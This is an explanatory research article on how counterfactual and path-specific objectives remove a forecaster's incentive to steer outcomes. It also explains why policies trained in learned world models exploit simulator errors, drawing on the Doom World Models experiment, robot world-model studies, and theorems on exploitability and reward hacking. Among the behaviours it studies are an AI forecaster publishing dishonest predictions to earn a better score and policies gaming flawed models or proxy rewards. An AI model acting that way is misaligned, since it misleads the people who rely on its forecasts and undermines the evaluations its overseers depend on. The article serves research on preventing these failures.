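# Exploitation of model errors when a predictor's counterfactual loss is computed in its own learned causal model

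## What does it mean to score a predictor inside its own causal model?

Counterfactual scoring is a way to train or grade a predictor whose forecasts influence the events they describe. It compares a forecast with what would have happened without some or all of the forecast's influence, rather than with what did happen, so that the predictor gains nothing by exerting that influence. What would have happened is usually unobservable, so someone has to calculate it from a causal model. In most realistic applications, that model is itself machine-learned and has errors. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, a system optimized through a learned model tends to end up relying on the model's errors, a failure known as model exploitation. Whether a predictor with a counterfactual score fails in the same way depends a good deal on how the score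 works.

### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, gave that name to prediction in which the published forecast changes the outcome it is about. A bank run makes a convenient case, and Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, put numbers on one. A newspaper's AI publishes a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the figure and decide whether to withdraw their money, so the actual probability of a run depends on the published one. In the example it is

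f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The published and actual probabilities agree at three values, 10%, 60% and 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues treat such fixed points as the honest forecasts, since a reader can rely on them.

Suppose the newspaper rewards its AI with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster with no power over the outcome earns the best expected score by reporting its real belief. One example is the quadratic score, which is twice the probability given to whatever happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities. Publishing 10% or 90% is honest and earns an expected 0.82. Publishing 60% is also honest but earns only 0.52, because a 60–40 event is harder to predict. The AI earns the highest expected score, 0.892, by dishonestly announcing a run with 100% certainty, which raises the actual probability to 94.6%.

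The same problem arises beyond this toy formula. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are situations with exactly one honest forecast in which some other forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond, an optimal forecast that stops short of certainty is almost surely not honest. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain why in *Performative Prediction*, a survey that shares its main title with an earlier work. They split a predictor's expected loss into two parts: the loss it would have in the world as it currently stands, and the change in loss that results when the world shifts in response to the predictor. They call reducing the first part learning and reducing the second part steering. A score based on realized outcomes rewards a given reduction in loss equally, whether it comes from learning or steering.

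Some remedies leave the prediction's influence in place. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) ask the forecaster for a separate prediction for each way that people might respond. This makes a correct forecast possible again, but they show that the classical scoring rules still fail to elicit it. Counterfactual scoring more directly tries to remove the reward for steering, so the designer needs an account of what the world would have been like without that steering.

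### Causal models, interventions and nested counterfactuals

A causal model consists of variables, arrows that mark direct causes, and an equation for each variable that determines its value from its causes and from background factors the model doesn't explain. For the newspaper, the variables could be the forecast, the depositors' belief about the bank, and the run, with one arrow from forecast to belief and another from belief to run. The state of the bank's finances can be a background factor.

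Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value, written, for example, as do(forecast = 90%). Observing a forecast of 90% is evidence that the bank's finances are bad, since bad finances usually produce high forecasts. Setting the forecast to 90% by hand provides no such evidence, so whatever follows from it is the effect of the announcement alone. Boeken and colleagues use this notation to define a correct performative forecast as one that equals the distribution of outcomes under do(that forecast).

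A counterfactual question also requires the background to stay as it was. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in *Causality*, illustrate this with a lawn. The sprinkler runs exactly when it isn't raining, and the grass turns green if either the rain or the sprinkler waters it. Today the sprinkler is on and the grass is green. Would the grass be green if the sprinkler had been off? The running sprinkler implies that it isn't raining. If we keep that fact fixed and switch the sprinkler off in the model, the grass is not green.

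Nested counterfactuals let different parts of the model respond to different settings of the same variable. The standard treatment is Pearl (2013), *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001. In its main example, a drug gives people headaches, they take aspirin for them, and the aspirin changes how well the drug works. The manufacturer is considering removing the side effect and wants to know whether the drug would still help. The relevant quantity is a patient's recovery with the drug, but with the aspirin intake they would have had without the drug. This is Y(x, Z(x*)), where Y(x, z) is recovery under treatment x and aspirin z, Z(x) is the aspirin a patient takes under treatment x, and x* is no treatment. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. This patient recovers when given the drug, but not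 in the nested counterfactual, where the aspirin stays at its untreated level of zero, so the drug's whole benefit depended on its effect on aspirin intake.

No trial shows this directly, because nobody can treat and not treat the same person at the same time.

### The path-specific objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned Pearl's construction into a training objective. They call a variable delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Their main example is a person's political beliefs. Another is the market price of an asset, which the law may forbid the system to influence. They call the remaining variables robust, and the system may influence these freely. It may influence the outcome through robust variables, but not through delicate ones.

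The designer also picks a default output ā, which for a forecaster could be making no announcement. The following procedure evaluates another output a.

1. Draw a set of values for the background factors.
2. Run the causal model with the default output ā, and note the value that the delicate variable takes. Call it Z(ā).
3. Run the model again with the same background and the output a, but hold the delicate variable at Z(ā), whatever a would have done to it.
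4. Read off the return, and average it over many draws of the background.

The objective is the expected value of U(a, Z(ā)), where U is the return. Strictly, a path-specific effect is the difference between this value and the expected return under ā, but the latter is the same for every candidate a, so it doesn't affect the choice.

This should work because of the structure of the causal graph. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that a single decision can carry an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the return. Step 3 removes every arrow by which the output could reach the delicate variable, so in the model that produces the score, there is no such chain and no incentive to control that variable.

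In the newspaper example, the delicate variable is depositors' belief and the default is silence. Suppose that without any announcement the probability of a run would be 30%. Because the outcome used for scoring no longer depends on the forecast, the AI gets the best expected score under a proper scoring rule by forecasting 30%, which is correct for a world with no announcement. But the newspaper does print the forecast and depositors read it, so by the formula above the actual probability of a run becomes 24.6%.

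The objective can also remove some of the forecast's influence and keep the rest. Suppose the bank's managers also read the newspaper and set cash aside when the forecast is worrying, and the designer is happy for the forecast to have that effect. The predictor is then scored on a run in which the managers respond to the printed figure but the depositors act as if no forecast had been printed.

The output can still affect the delicate variable in reality. Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that their method removes the incentive to influence that variable but does not prevent side effects. It therefore yields safe behaviour only where unmotivated influence is mostly harmless, a property they call stability and admit is hard to prove. In their recommender simulation, users' tastes drifted even when recommendations were random.

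### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues show the mechanism in an example small enough to check by hand. An agent is trying to reach an ice cream cone before it melts. The long route always gets it there, but most of the ice cream has melted by then. A person is standing on the quicker, short route beside a river, and the agent can push them into the water. The person's position is the delicate variable.

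| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
| Short way | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | person goes into the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent that maximizes reward barges, then takes the short way and collects 10. The path-specific agent evaluates its options with the person's position held at "on the path". Barging then earns 0 and leaves the short way blocked, so the short way earns nothing either. The long way earns 1, so the agent takes it. Farquhar and colleagues compare the two agents by a standard closer to what people want, adding a penalty of 11 for barging that neither agent has in its objective. The ordinary agent scores −1 on this measure, and the path-specific agent scores 1.

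In this toy world, a designer could have written the penalty into the reward. The method is for cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty or would risk trying.

In one variant, the agent acts at random a tenth of the time and occasionally knocks the person into the river by accident. On its next move, the person's position is held fixed at "in the river", so the agent takes the short route for a reward of 10. Its average reward rises to 1.43, or 0.9 with the penalty counted, which is still far above the ordinary agent's. Farquhar and colleagues consider this responsiveness a merit in many cases, because the agent adapts to changes in the delicate variable without having any reason to cause them. However, nothing in the objective rewards the agent for helping the person out of the river.

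### Estimating the natural course of the delicate variable

Step 2 of the procedure requires a value for the delicate variable under the default. This value is easy to find in the barging world, because the person stays put unless somebody pushes them. Beliefs and prices change on their own, so their values under the default have to be estimated, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do this.

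The most principled option is the policy baseline. The designer specifies a trustworthy default policy, simulates the whole system under it, and takes the value of the delicate variable from that simulation. In the newspaper example, this means simulating what depositors would do over the coming weeks if no forecast were printed. The model must be good enough to simulate everything that affects the depositors.

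When no such model is available, a state baseline uses a rule for how the delicate variable tends to evolve from its present state. For example, the rule might be that confidence in a bank falls slightly each week after bad quarterly results. The rule can come from past records, and it is only as reliable as the assumption that the pattern will continue.

The crudest option, a fixed state, holds the delicate variable at its current or initial value. The newspaper would use today's survey of depositors and assume no change. This is reasonable over short periods, and has the advantage that the fixed value is a measurement.

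Whichever the designer chooses, the estimate must not depend on anything downstream of the output under evaluation, or the incentive returns. Everitt and colleagues had already met a version of this problem when they proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of the user's actual clicks, so that changing the user's opinions would bring no reward. Farquhar and colleagues interpret this as a fixed-state baseline. Everitt and colleagues warn, though, that the click model must predict what the original user would click on. If its training data include clicks from people whose opinions earlier posts had already changed, the score again includes the effect the designers meant to exclude.

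That warning applies to more than the baseline. If the baseline is a fixed state, the designer doesn't have to model how the delicate variable changes. But step 3 still requires the return a given output would bring with the delicate variable held fixed, and that return is computed from the causal model under all three baselines.

### Observed outcomes and simulated ones

Some counterfactual scores need no model. In an Alignment Forum post about oracles (AI systems that only answer questions), Rubi and Johannes describe the best-known arrangement, which goes back to Stuart Armstrong. On a small, randomly chosen share of occasions, the operators hide the prediction until the question has resolved, and they update the predictor only on those occasions. The outcome is then a real one that occurred without anyone having seen the prediction. Such erasure episodes are slow and expensive, and they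 show only what happens when nobody sees the prediction.

A path-specific objective usually depends on an outcome that never happens. For example, bank managers never act on a published forecast while depositors in the same town behave as if the newspaper had printed nothing. Real-world data can help to estimate such quantities, but, as *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) points out, some path-specific effects cannot be identified from data without stronger assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues therefore compute the objective in simulation. In their experiments the simulator was the environment itself, so it was exactly right. Outside such experiments it would be a learned model. Rubi and Johannes argue that, because nobody can verify a counterfactual outcome from outside, training may push an oracle towards a model of the counterfactual world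 that is less accurate and easier to predict.

The model-computed loss of an output is its counterfactual loss evaluated in the learned causal model. The true counterfactual loss is the same expression, with the same default output and forbidden paths, evaluated with the world's real causal mechanisms. Training minimizes the model-computed loss because only that loss is available during training. The exploitation gap is the true counterfactual loss minus the model-computed loss, at the output that training produces.

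In the river example, suppose the learned model makes a single mistake, assigning a reward of 3 to the short way even when the person is standing on it. With loss defined as negative reward, the model computes a loss of −3 for the short way and −1 for the long way, so the agent takes the short way. The person blocks its path, so the true counterfactual loss of the short way is 0, which is 3 higher than the model-computed loss.

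In that case ordinary experience would soon expose the mistake, since the person really is on the path and the reward never arrives. A forecaster's mistake can be harder to notice. Suppose the newspaper's learned model puts the probability of a run without any announcement at 20%, when it is really 30%, and the loss is one minus the quadratic score. The AI publishes 20%. Its model-computed loss is 0.32, and its true counterfactual loss is 0.44. But depositors react to the printed forecast, and the actual probability of a run becomes 15.8%, which gives an expected loss on realized outcomes of about 0.27. An editor who checked the AI against events would find a lower loss than its model had computed, even though the loss the designers meant to minimize is considerably higher than the model computed.

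## Why do policies trained in a learned simulator exploit its errors?

One wrong reward in the river example was enough to send the agent down a blocked path. A learned simulator of a game or a robot contains many errors of different sizes. Reinforcement learning researchers have measured how agents trained in such simulators perform in the real environment. Part of the problem is statistical, because the option with the highest estimated value is usually one whose estimate is too high. Training makes this worse because it takes the agent into situations where the simulator had little data, and because each simulated step builds on the errors of the step before.

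### The model-based training loop

Model-based reinforcement learning replaces some or all of the real environment with a world model, a learned model of how the environment responds to actions. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state, and its return is the total reward it collects, often with later rewards counting for less. The usual loop has four steps.

1. Run some policy in the real environment and record each state, action, reward and next state. The first policy may simply act at random.
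2. Fit the world model to these records, so that it predicts the reward and the next state from the current state and action.
3. Improve the policy inside the model. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the next state, and that prediction becomes the starting point for the next action. A simulated trajectory of this kind is a rollout. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its simulated return, and repeats this many times.
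4. Deploy the policy in the real environment. Many systems record what happens there and return to step 2.

People train policies in learned simulators because real experience is slow and expensive to collect, and on a robot it can be dangerous. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a small one-wheeled robot that learned to race from 11 minutes of real driving and beat a conventional controller. The robot used a world model with safeguards against the model's errors.

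The weak point is step 3. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) studies the pure form of this step, in which one learned model generates the rollouts, a second scores them, and the algorithm updates the policy without using the real environment. If the model overrates some behaviour, nothing in step 3 reveals the error.

Frauenknecht and colleagues write the problem as an inequality,

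η(π) ≥ η̂(π) − C,

where η(π) is the return that policy π earns in reality, η̂(π) is its return in the model, and C is the most by which the model can overrate it. If loss is negative return, then η̂(π) − η(π) corresponds to the exploitation gap. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses a different definition, under which a model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round, and proves that this is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies. The two definitions can come apart. A model that overrates every policy by the same 100 points has a large gap, but it still picks out the best policy.

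### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose an optimizer chooses among K candidate policies that all have the same true return v. The model's estimate for candidate i is v + eᵢ, where the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Every estimate is then right on average. But the optimizer takes the candidate with the highest estimate, and since the true returns are equal, that is the candidate with the largest error. Its expected overestimate is

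E[max(e₁, …, e_K)] = σ · m_K, with m_K = ∫ x · K φ(x) Φ(x)^(K−1) dx.

Here φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. The integrand covers the case where one of the K draws equals x and the other K − 1 fall below it. m_K is about 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. So an optimizer that compares 1,000 equally good policies picks one that the model overrates by more than three standard deviations on average, even though the model has no bias towards any of them.

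In this example the choice does no damage, because all the candidates are equally good. Suppose their true returns are also normally distributed, with standard deviation τ and independent of the errors. The chosen candidate's true return is then above average by m_K τ²/√(σ² + τ²), and the model overestimates it by m_K σ²/√(σ² + τ²). With σ = τ and 100 candidates, both come to about 1.77σ. Half of the apparent gain is real, and searching more candidates still finds better policies.

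Selection alone therefore explains why the chosen policy falls short of its estimate better than it explains why the policy performs badly. Optimization makes real performance worse only if the large errors are concentrated among the bad policies. For example, the candidates might be 900 policies that behave much like the recorded data, with a true return of 10 and errors of standard deviation 1, and 100 unfamiliar ones with a true return of 0 and errors of standard deviation 10. The highest estimate will be around 13.2 in the familiar group and 25.1 in the unfamiliar group, so the optimizer will almost always pick an unfamiliar policy, whose true return is 0.

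Real training algorithms adjust a policy gradually instead of choosing from a list, and similar policies share many of the same errors, so nobody can determine K from a training run. The kind of error also matters. Timor and colleagues show that zero-mean reward noise leaves the direction of the policy update correct on average and adds variance that shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. A fixed error in a learned model doesn't average out, because the policy receives the same false reward every time it returns to the same state.

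### Unfamiliar states and compounding errors

Training works much like the example with the 100 unfamiliar policies. The model fits the states that the data-collecting policy visited. As step 3 changes the policy, it starts to visit states where no data constrained the model, so the model's errors there can be large in either direction. The policy learns to avoid the unfamiliar states that the model underrates and to seek out the ones it overrates. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, notes that a fixed simulator fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits.

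Errors also build up along a rollout, because the model receives its own predictions as input. A slightly wrong prediction at the first step gives the second step a slightly wrong starting point, which may itself lie outside the data. Frauenknecht and colleagues give a bound that captures both effects. Up to a constant factor,

C ∝ Σₜ γᵗ Σₖ≤ₜ dₖ, for t from 0 to T.

T is the last step of the rollout and γ is the discount on later rewards. dₖ is the largest mismatch between the model's predictions and reality at step k, over all states and actions for which the optimizer is allowed to use the model. We use the largest mismatch rather than the average because the optimizer may end up at the state and action where the mismatch is largest. The inner sum appears because every earlier mismatch carries over into step t.

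If the worst mismatch is the same d at every step and there is no discounting, the double sum equals d(T + 1)(T + 2)/2. That is 10d for T = 3, 136d for T = 15 and about 126,000d for T = 500, so the bound grows roughly with the square of the rollout's length. This is the worst case, and errors in practice may partly cancel.

Current systems show this drift. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a video model with about 5 billion parameters to predict what a robot's camera will show after each movement. On a standard measure, the visual difference between predicted and real frames rose from 0.047 over 128 frames to 0.063 over 256 and 0.091 over 512.

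### The 2018 shooting-game experiment

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) contains the best-known demonstration of model exploitation. The agent plays a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which it has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to a limit of 2,100, or about a minute. An average of 750 over 100 attempts counts as solving the task.

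Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rounds of a game played at random. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the agent would die, from the current numbers and the agent's action. They then used the second network to simulate the game, and an evolutionary algorithm searched for a 1,088-parameter controller that survived as long as possible in the simulation.

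In early runs, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some rounds. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving a certain way. These movements don't have the same effects in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could also read the predictive network's hidden state, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

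To remedy this, they made the simulation more random. The predictive network outputs a probability distribution over what comes next, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely the simulation samples from it. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures, then tested the controllers in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
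|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent acting at random survives for 210 steps in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model did slightly worse than random play. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulation almost always follows the most likely continuation, in which no monster fires, and Ha and Schmidhuber report that this happens whatever the agent does. Almost any controller would score close to 2,100 there, so the controller learns nothing from training, and its result has little to do with learning to exploit the model's errors.

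Higher temperatures add random variation to the simulation, which makes it hard for a controller to depend on one precise sequence of wrong predictions. At 1.15, the simulation was harder than the real game, so the agent scored higher in the game than in the simulation. At 1.30, the simulation was so difficult that the controller learned less. Scores varied widely between rounds, with a standard deviation of more than 500 steps at 1.15 in both environments. Finding the best temperature also required playing the real game, because the temperature that gave the highest score in the simulation gave the lowest score in the game.

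### Large world models in 2025 and 2026

Ha and Schmidhuber's predictive network had fewer than 2 million parameters. Researchers now train robot policies inside video generators with billions of parameters, and these can accurately evaluate a policy that stays fixed. *WoVR+* (2026) compared success rates in a world model and on a real robot for six combinations of task and policy, with 120 attempts in each environment, and found a correlation of 0.97. *PrimeSim* (2026) ranked eight policies in the same order as a conventional physics simulator, and the success rates differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points.

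Those policies were not trained in the model used to evaluate them, and the results differ when a policy is. Jiang and colleagues tracked a robot-arm policy trained inside a world model, using LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, as the real environment. Before they updated the world model, the policy's success inside it could keep rising while its success on LIBERO lagged behind.

Their further comparisons separate the two causes fairly well. The policy began with an average success rate of 50.0% on two groups of tasks. Training in a world model fitted to 2,500 trajectories from the original policy raised this to 77.5%. Replacing 1,000 of those trajectories with ones from the partly trained policy raised it to 82.5%. The amount of data was the same, so the extra five points suggest that the first model was inaccurate in the situations the improved policy reached. The 82.5% version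 also started some rollouts close to the decisive moment of a task, so that the model had fewer steps to simulate before it. Without that change, success fell to 79.7%. Every version still finished far above 50%, so even the least accurate simulator was well worth training in.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) rebuilt a learned simulator of ANYmal D, a walking robot, from 10,000 rows of recorded data. The rebuilt versions predicted held-out recordings accurately. Policies trained in them fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes in the learned simulators, but in all 80 episodes in a physics simulator.

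The recordings contained no falls, so the network meant to predict them had no examples to learn from. Even when given the robot's true history, it predicted only 0 to 12% of falls less than 0.2 seconds away. The failed policies' simulated states and commands also lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recordings than those of the policy published with the original simulator. The low error on held-out recordings did not reveal these problems, because those recordings also showed only successful walking. A version with five prediction heads overpredicted falls, predicting one in every episode by about step 17. Of the two policies trained in it, one stood still and the other fell every time.

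Video models of robot arms are often too optimistic. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline models tended to show a failed grasp as a success. A line fitted to their predictions put the predicted success rate at 0.919 times the true rate plus 0.087, so a policy that always failed would be credited with succeeding almost 9% of the time. A policy trained in such a model is rewarded for these false successes. *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) trained one policy in a world model with such errors about the consequences of actions, and another in a repaired version of the same model. In 200 attempts each on real hardware, the policy from the flawed model succeeded 46.0% of the time and the policy from the repaired model 76.5%. On a task with two steps, the rates were 14% and 62%.

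Not every large model shows a gap after training. The *PrimeSim* experiments also trained a policy entirely inside the model, for 200 steps. Success in the physics simulator rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, and the model's own estimate rose from 60.1% to 71.9%, so the model's estimate was slightly low both before and after training. The training was deliberately short, and nobody tested the policy on a physical robot. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) compared several world models as training environments and found that training in each one improved the starting policy, in the best cases from 43.8% to 75.0% on one task and from 55.1% to 70.7% on another. Training in the benchmark's own simulator produced better results. The comparison uses the best score reached at any point in training, so it would not show a later decline caused by the policy exploiting the model.

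Such results don't show how reliable a model would be under a longer search. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), another survey, recommends testing directly whether a policy can gain from visual artifacts, impossible contacts or mistakes about when a task has ended. It adds that a model that fails this test may still be useful for ranking policies over short horizons.

### Why Dream-MPC found little exploitation

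In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) looked for model exploitation in their own system and found little sign of it. Their method is a form of model predictive control, in which the agent plans a short way ahead, carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again. In the version they tested for exploitation, the agent generates five candidate action sequences of 15 steps from a learned policy. It adjusts each sequence once in the direction that raises the predicted return, then acts on the best one.

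Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, where the agent must swing a two-part pendulum upright, across three training runs with ten test episodes each. The differences were small, even though this version of the method had no penalty for uncertain predictions. They conclude that the policy "may not exploit the learned model", and suggest the short horizon and constant replanning as reasons.

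Both reasons fit the mechanisms above. Errors can build up over only 15 steps, compared with as many as 2,100 in the Doom experiment. If a plan depends on a false prediction ten steps ahead, the agent takes one action towards it and then replans from what it actually observes. The false prediction can still distort that first action, but the agent is never committed to the rest of the plan. This correction requires observing the real result of every action, which is impossible for a predictor scored on an event that never happens.

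Dream-MPC also searches little. It queries its world model 75 times per action, while PlaNet, an earlier planner in the same comparison, makes 120,000 queries. If the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, choosing the best-scoring of five overrates it by only about 1.16σ, before the single adjustment adds to that.

The training procedure probably also helps prevent exploitation, though Spieler and Behnke don't say so. After every 100 updates, the agent acts in the real environment again and adds the new episode to its data. If the policy drifts into states that the model predicts badly, the next round of fitting includes examples of them. By contrast, Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom model learned only from random play, and the training data for the walking robot's simulators contained no falls.

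This evidence comes from one task, and Spieler and Behnke say their models of other environments may be less accurate. In a related version of the method, longer horizons and more rounds of adjustment sometimes lowered real performance. Spieler and Behnke think this may be because the model predicts inaccurately beyond the horizon it was trained on.

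## Can a model be accurate enough to rule exploitation out?

Robot policies trained in flawed world models still improved in reality, and the returns that Dream-MPC predicted stayed close to those it achieved. Whether exploitation stops once a model reaches a certain accuracy depends on how large a mistake has to be to count. Almost every imperfect model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Large reversals are avoidable over short horizons, but guaranteeing this requires a limit on the model's largest error anywhere, and developers usually measure its average error on recorded data.

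### Why almost every imperfect model reverses some ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares two transition models, which give the probability of each next state after each action. One describes the real environment and the other is learned. As before, η(π) is the return of policy π in reality and η̂(π) its return in the learned model. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

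η(π) > η(π′) and η̂(π′) > η̂(π).

The theorem states that a pair of models is exploitable on any policy set that contains an open subset, unless either model is trivial or the two are equivalent. A model is trivial if every policy earns the same return in it, and two models are equivalent if they rank all policies identically. A policy here is a list of action probabilities for each state. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy and every other policy whose probabilities are close enough to that policy's.

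The proof uses the gradient of each return, which is the direction of policy change that raises the return fastest. Suppose the gradients of η and η̂ point in different directions at some policy in the open subset. Then some change to that policy raises one return and lowers the other. A small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders, and both policies are in the subset because it is open.

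Otherwise the two gradients point the same way throughout the open subset. Because each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, this agreement extends to all policies. Any change that raises one return then raises the other, so the models are equivalent, which the theorem excludes.

A small example shows how weak this condition is. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, the real gradient is (1, 0), and the model's gradient is (1, 0.1), less than 6 degrees away. A small change in the direction (−1, 20) raises the model's return and lowers the real one by the same amount, so the model is exploitable. Training would not make that change, because it follows the model's gradient, which here also raises the real return. Only 3% of all directions raise one return while lowering the other. The danger grows later in training, because once the policy has made the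 real improvements, the remaining gradient in the model may come mostly from the model's errors.

The theorem also implies that reversals occur among policies a sensible algorithm might produce, not only among erratic or incompetent ones. The set of policies whose return is within some small margin of the best contains an open subset, because we can slightly alter all the action probabilities of a policy comfortably inside the margin and stay inside. The same is true of the set of nearly deterministic policies, which choose one action in each state with a probability of at least, say, 99%.

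### Reward hacking and finite policy sets

The definition copies an earlier one for rewards. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward hackable if it ranks some pair of policies one way and the true reward ranks them the other way. For example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values all three equally. If the proxy gives reward only for the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the opposite. If it gives reward for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists among the eight possible sets of rooms.

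A reversal does appear once the robot is allowed to act at random. Suppose one policy is to clean only the attic, and another is to always clean the kitchen and to clean the bedroom nine times out of ten. The proxy reward is 1 for the first policy and averages 0.9 for the second, but the second is worth an average of 1.9 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues proved that any non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of rewards is hackable on a policy set with an open subset. Their proof relies on a return being a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state. The proof does not carry over to world models because changing the transition model changes those frequencies, while changing the reward does not. The gradient argument works for both rewards and transition models, and gives the result about rewards as a special case.

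The parallel between reward functions and transition models does not hold for finite policy sets. Skalse and colleagues showed that, on such a set, every reward function has a non-trivial, non-equivalent alternative that is safe to optimize in its place. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a minor condition to this result and shows that transition models have no such guarantee. The paper's counterexample has two states, each with one action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0. Of three policies, one always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and one does so in a single state. The process is equally likely to start in either state, so the third policy's return falls between the other two whatever the transitions are. The three policies therefore rank in the same order under every transition model, so no non-equivalent model exists. Nobody yet has a simple test for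 which models are unexploitable on a finite set.

In principle, though, high accuracy is enough. If any two policies in the set with different real returns differ by at least Δ, a model whose error on every return is less than Δ/2 cannot put any such pair in the wrong order. But finding Δ requires knowing the real returns. Δ can also be very small, since even an environment with 30 states and two actions has over a billion deterministic policies.

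### The safe horizon

A reversal of a thousandth of a point matters little, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also gives a relaxed definition. Two models are ε-exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that π earns over ε more than π′ in reality but over ε less than π′ in the learned model. Setting ε = 0 gives the original definition.

Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1. The model error δ is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next state, over all states and actions. The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter when γ is the discount on later rewards. Reversals larger than ε are impossible, on every policy set, if the effective horizon is no longer than

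H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With a tolerance of ε = 1, which is the most that a single step can pay, the formula gives these horizons:

| Model error δ | Safe effective horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 steps |
| 0.01 | 11 steps |
| 0.001 | 32.6 steps |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps |

A tenfold improvement in accuracy therefore makes the horizon about three times as long. The Doom agent could survive for 2,100 steps, and an effective horizon of that length would require δ to be about 0.0000002, or about 0.00002 if we tolerate reversals of 100 steps of survival.

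The formula follows from a limit on how far a model can misjudge a single policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that with correct rewards and an effective horizon h, the misjudgement is at most

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

If a model ranks two policies in the wrong order, and both the true gap between them and the gap in the model exceed ε, then the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. This cannot happen if B ≤ ε. For h = 11 and δ = 0.01, B = 11 − 11/1.1 = 1.

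Older versions of this limit were much looser over long horizons because they added another δ of misplaced probability at every step, even after all of it had been misplaced. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. With h = 100, δ = 0.01 and a maximum return of 100, the old limit is 99 and theirs is about 50.

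A two-state example proves that the safe horizon can't be improved without further assumptions. In the rewarding state, one action is safe and the other leads to a permanent dead end with probability δ. The learned model swaps the two actions. With δ = 0.01 and h = 11, always choosing the safe action earns 11 and always choosing the risky one earns 10, but in the model these returns are reversed. The model is wrong by only one percentage point on two transitions, yet planning with it selects the risky policy.

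Most models fall short of this worst case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares the largest actual reversal with the limit for two exploitable pairs of models with an effective horizon of 10. The pair with δ = 0.81 had a largest reversal of 0.66, against a limit of 8.79. The more accurate pair, with δ = 0.64, had a largest reversal of 4.35, against a limit of 8.52. The amount of error alone is a poor guide to the damage, which depends heavily on which transitions are wrong.

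### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

Developers can rarely compute δ, since it is a maximum over every state and action, including those nobody has recorded. Instead, they select models by average error in predicting the next step. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the problem with this, which is that the model is trained to predict well but the planner needs it to be good for choosing actions.

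Researchers trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot, then compared each model's accuracy with the reward a planner earned using it. Planners tended to earn more with models that were more accurate on recordings of expert behaviour. Accuracy on data covering the whole range of states showed no clear relationship with reward.

Lambert and colleagues also made a bad model on purpose. They started with a cart model that gave its planner a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, searching for the lowest reward while penalizing any loss of accuracy on held-out data. The reward fell to 98 and the accuracy rose slightly. Because they searched for this model deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one like it. It does show that accuracy on held-out data can fail to distinguish a model that is good for planning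 from one that is much worse.

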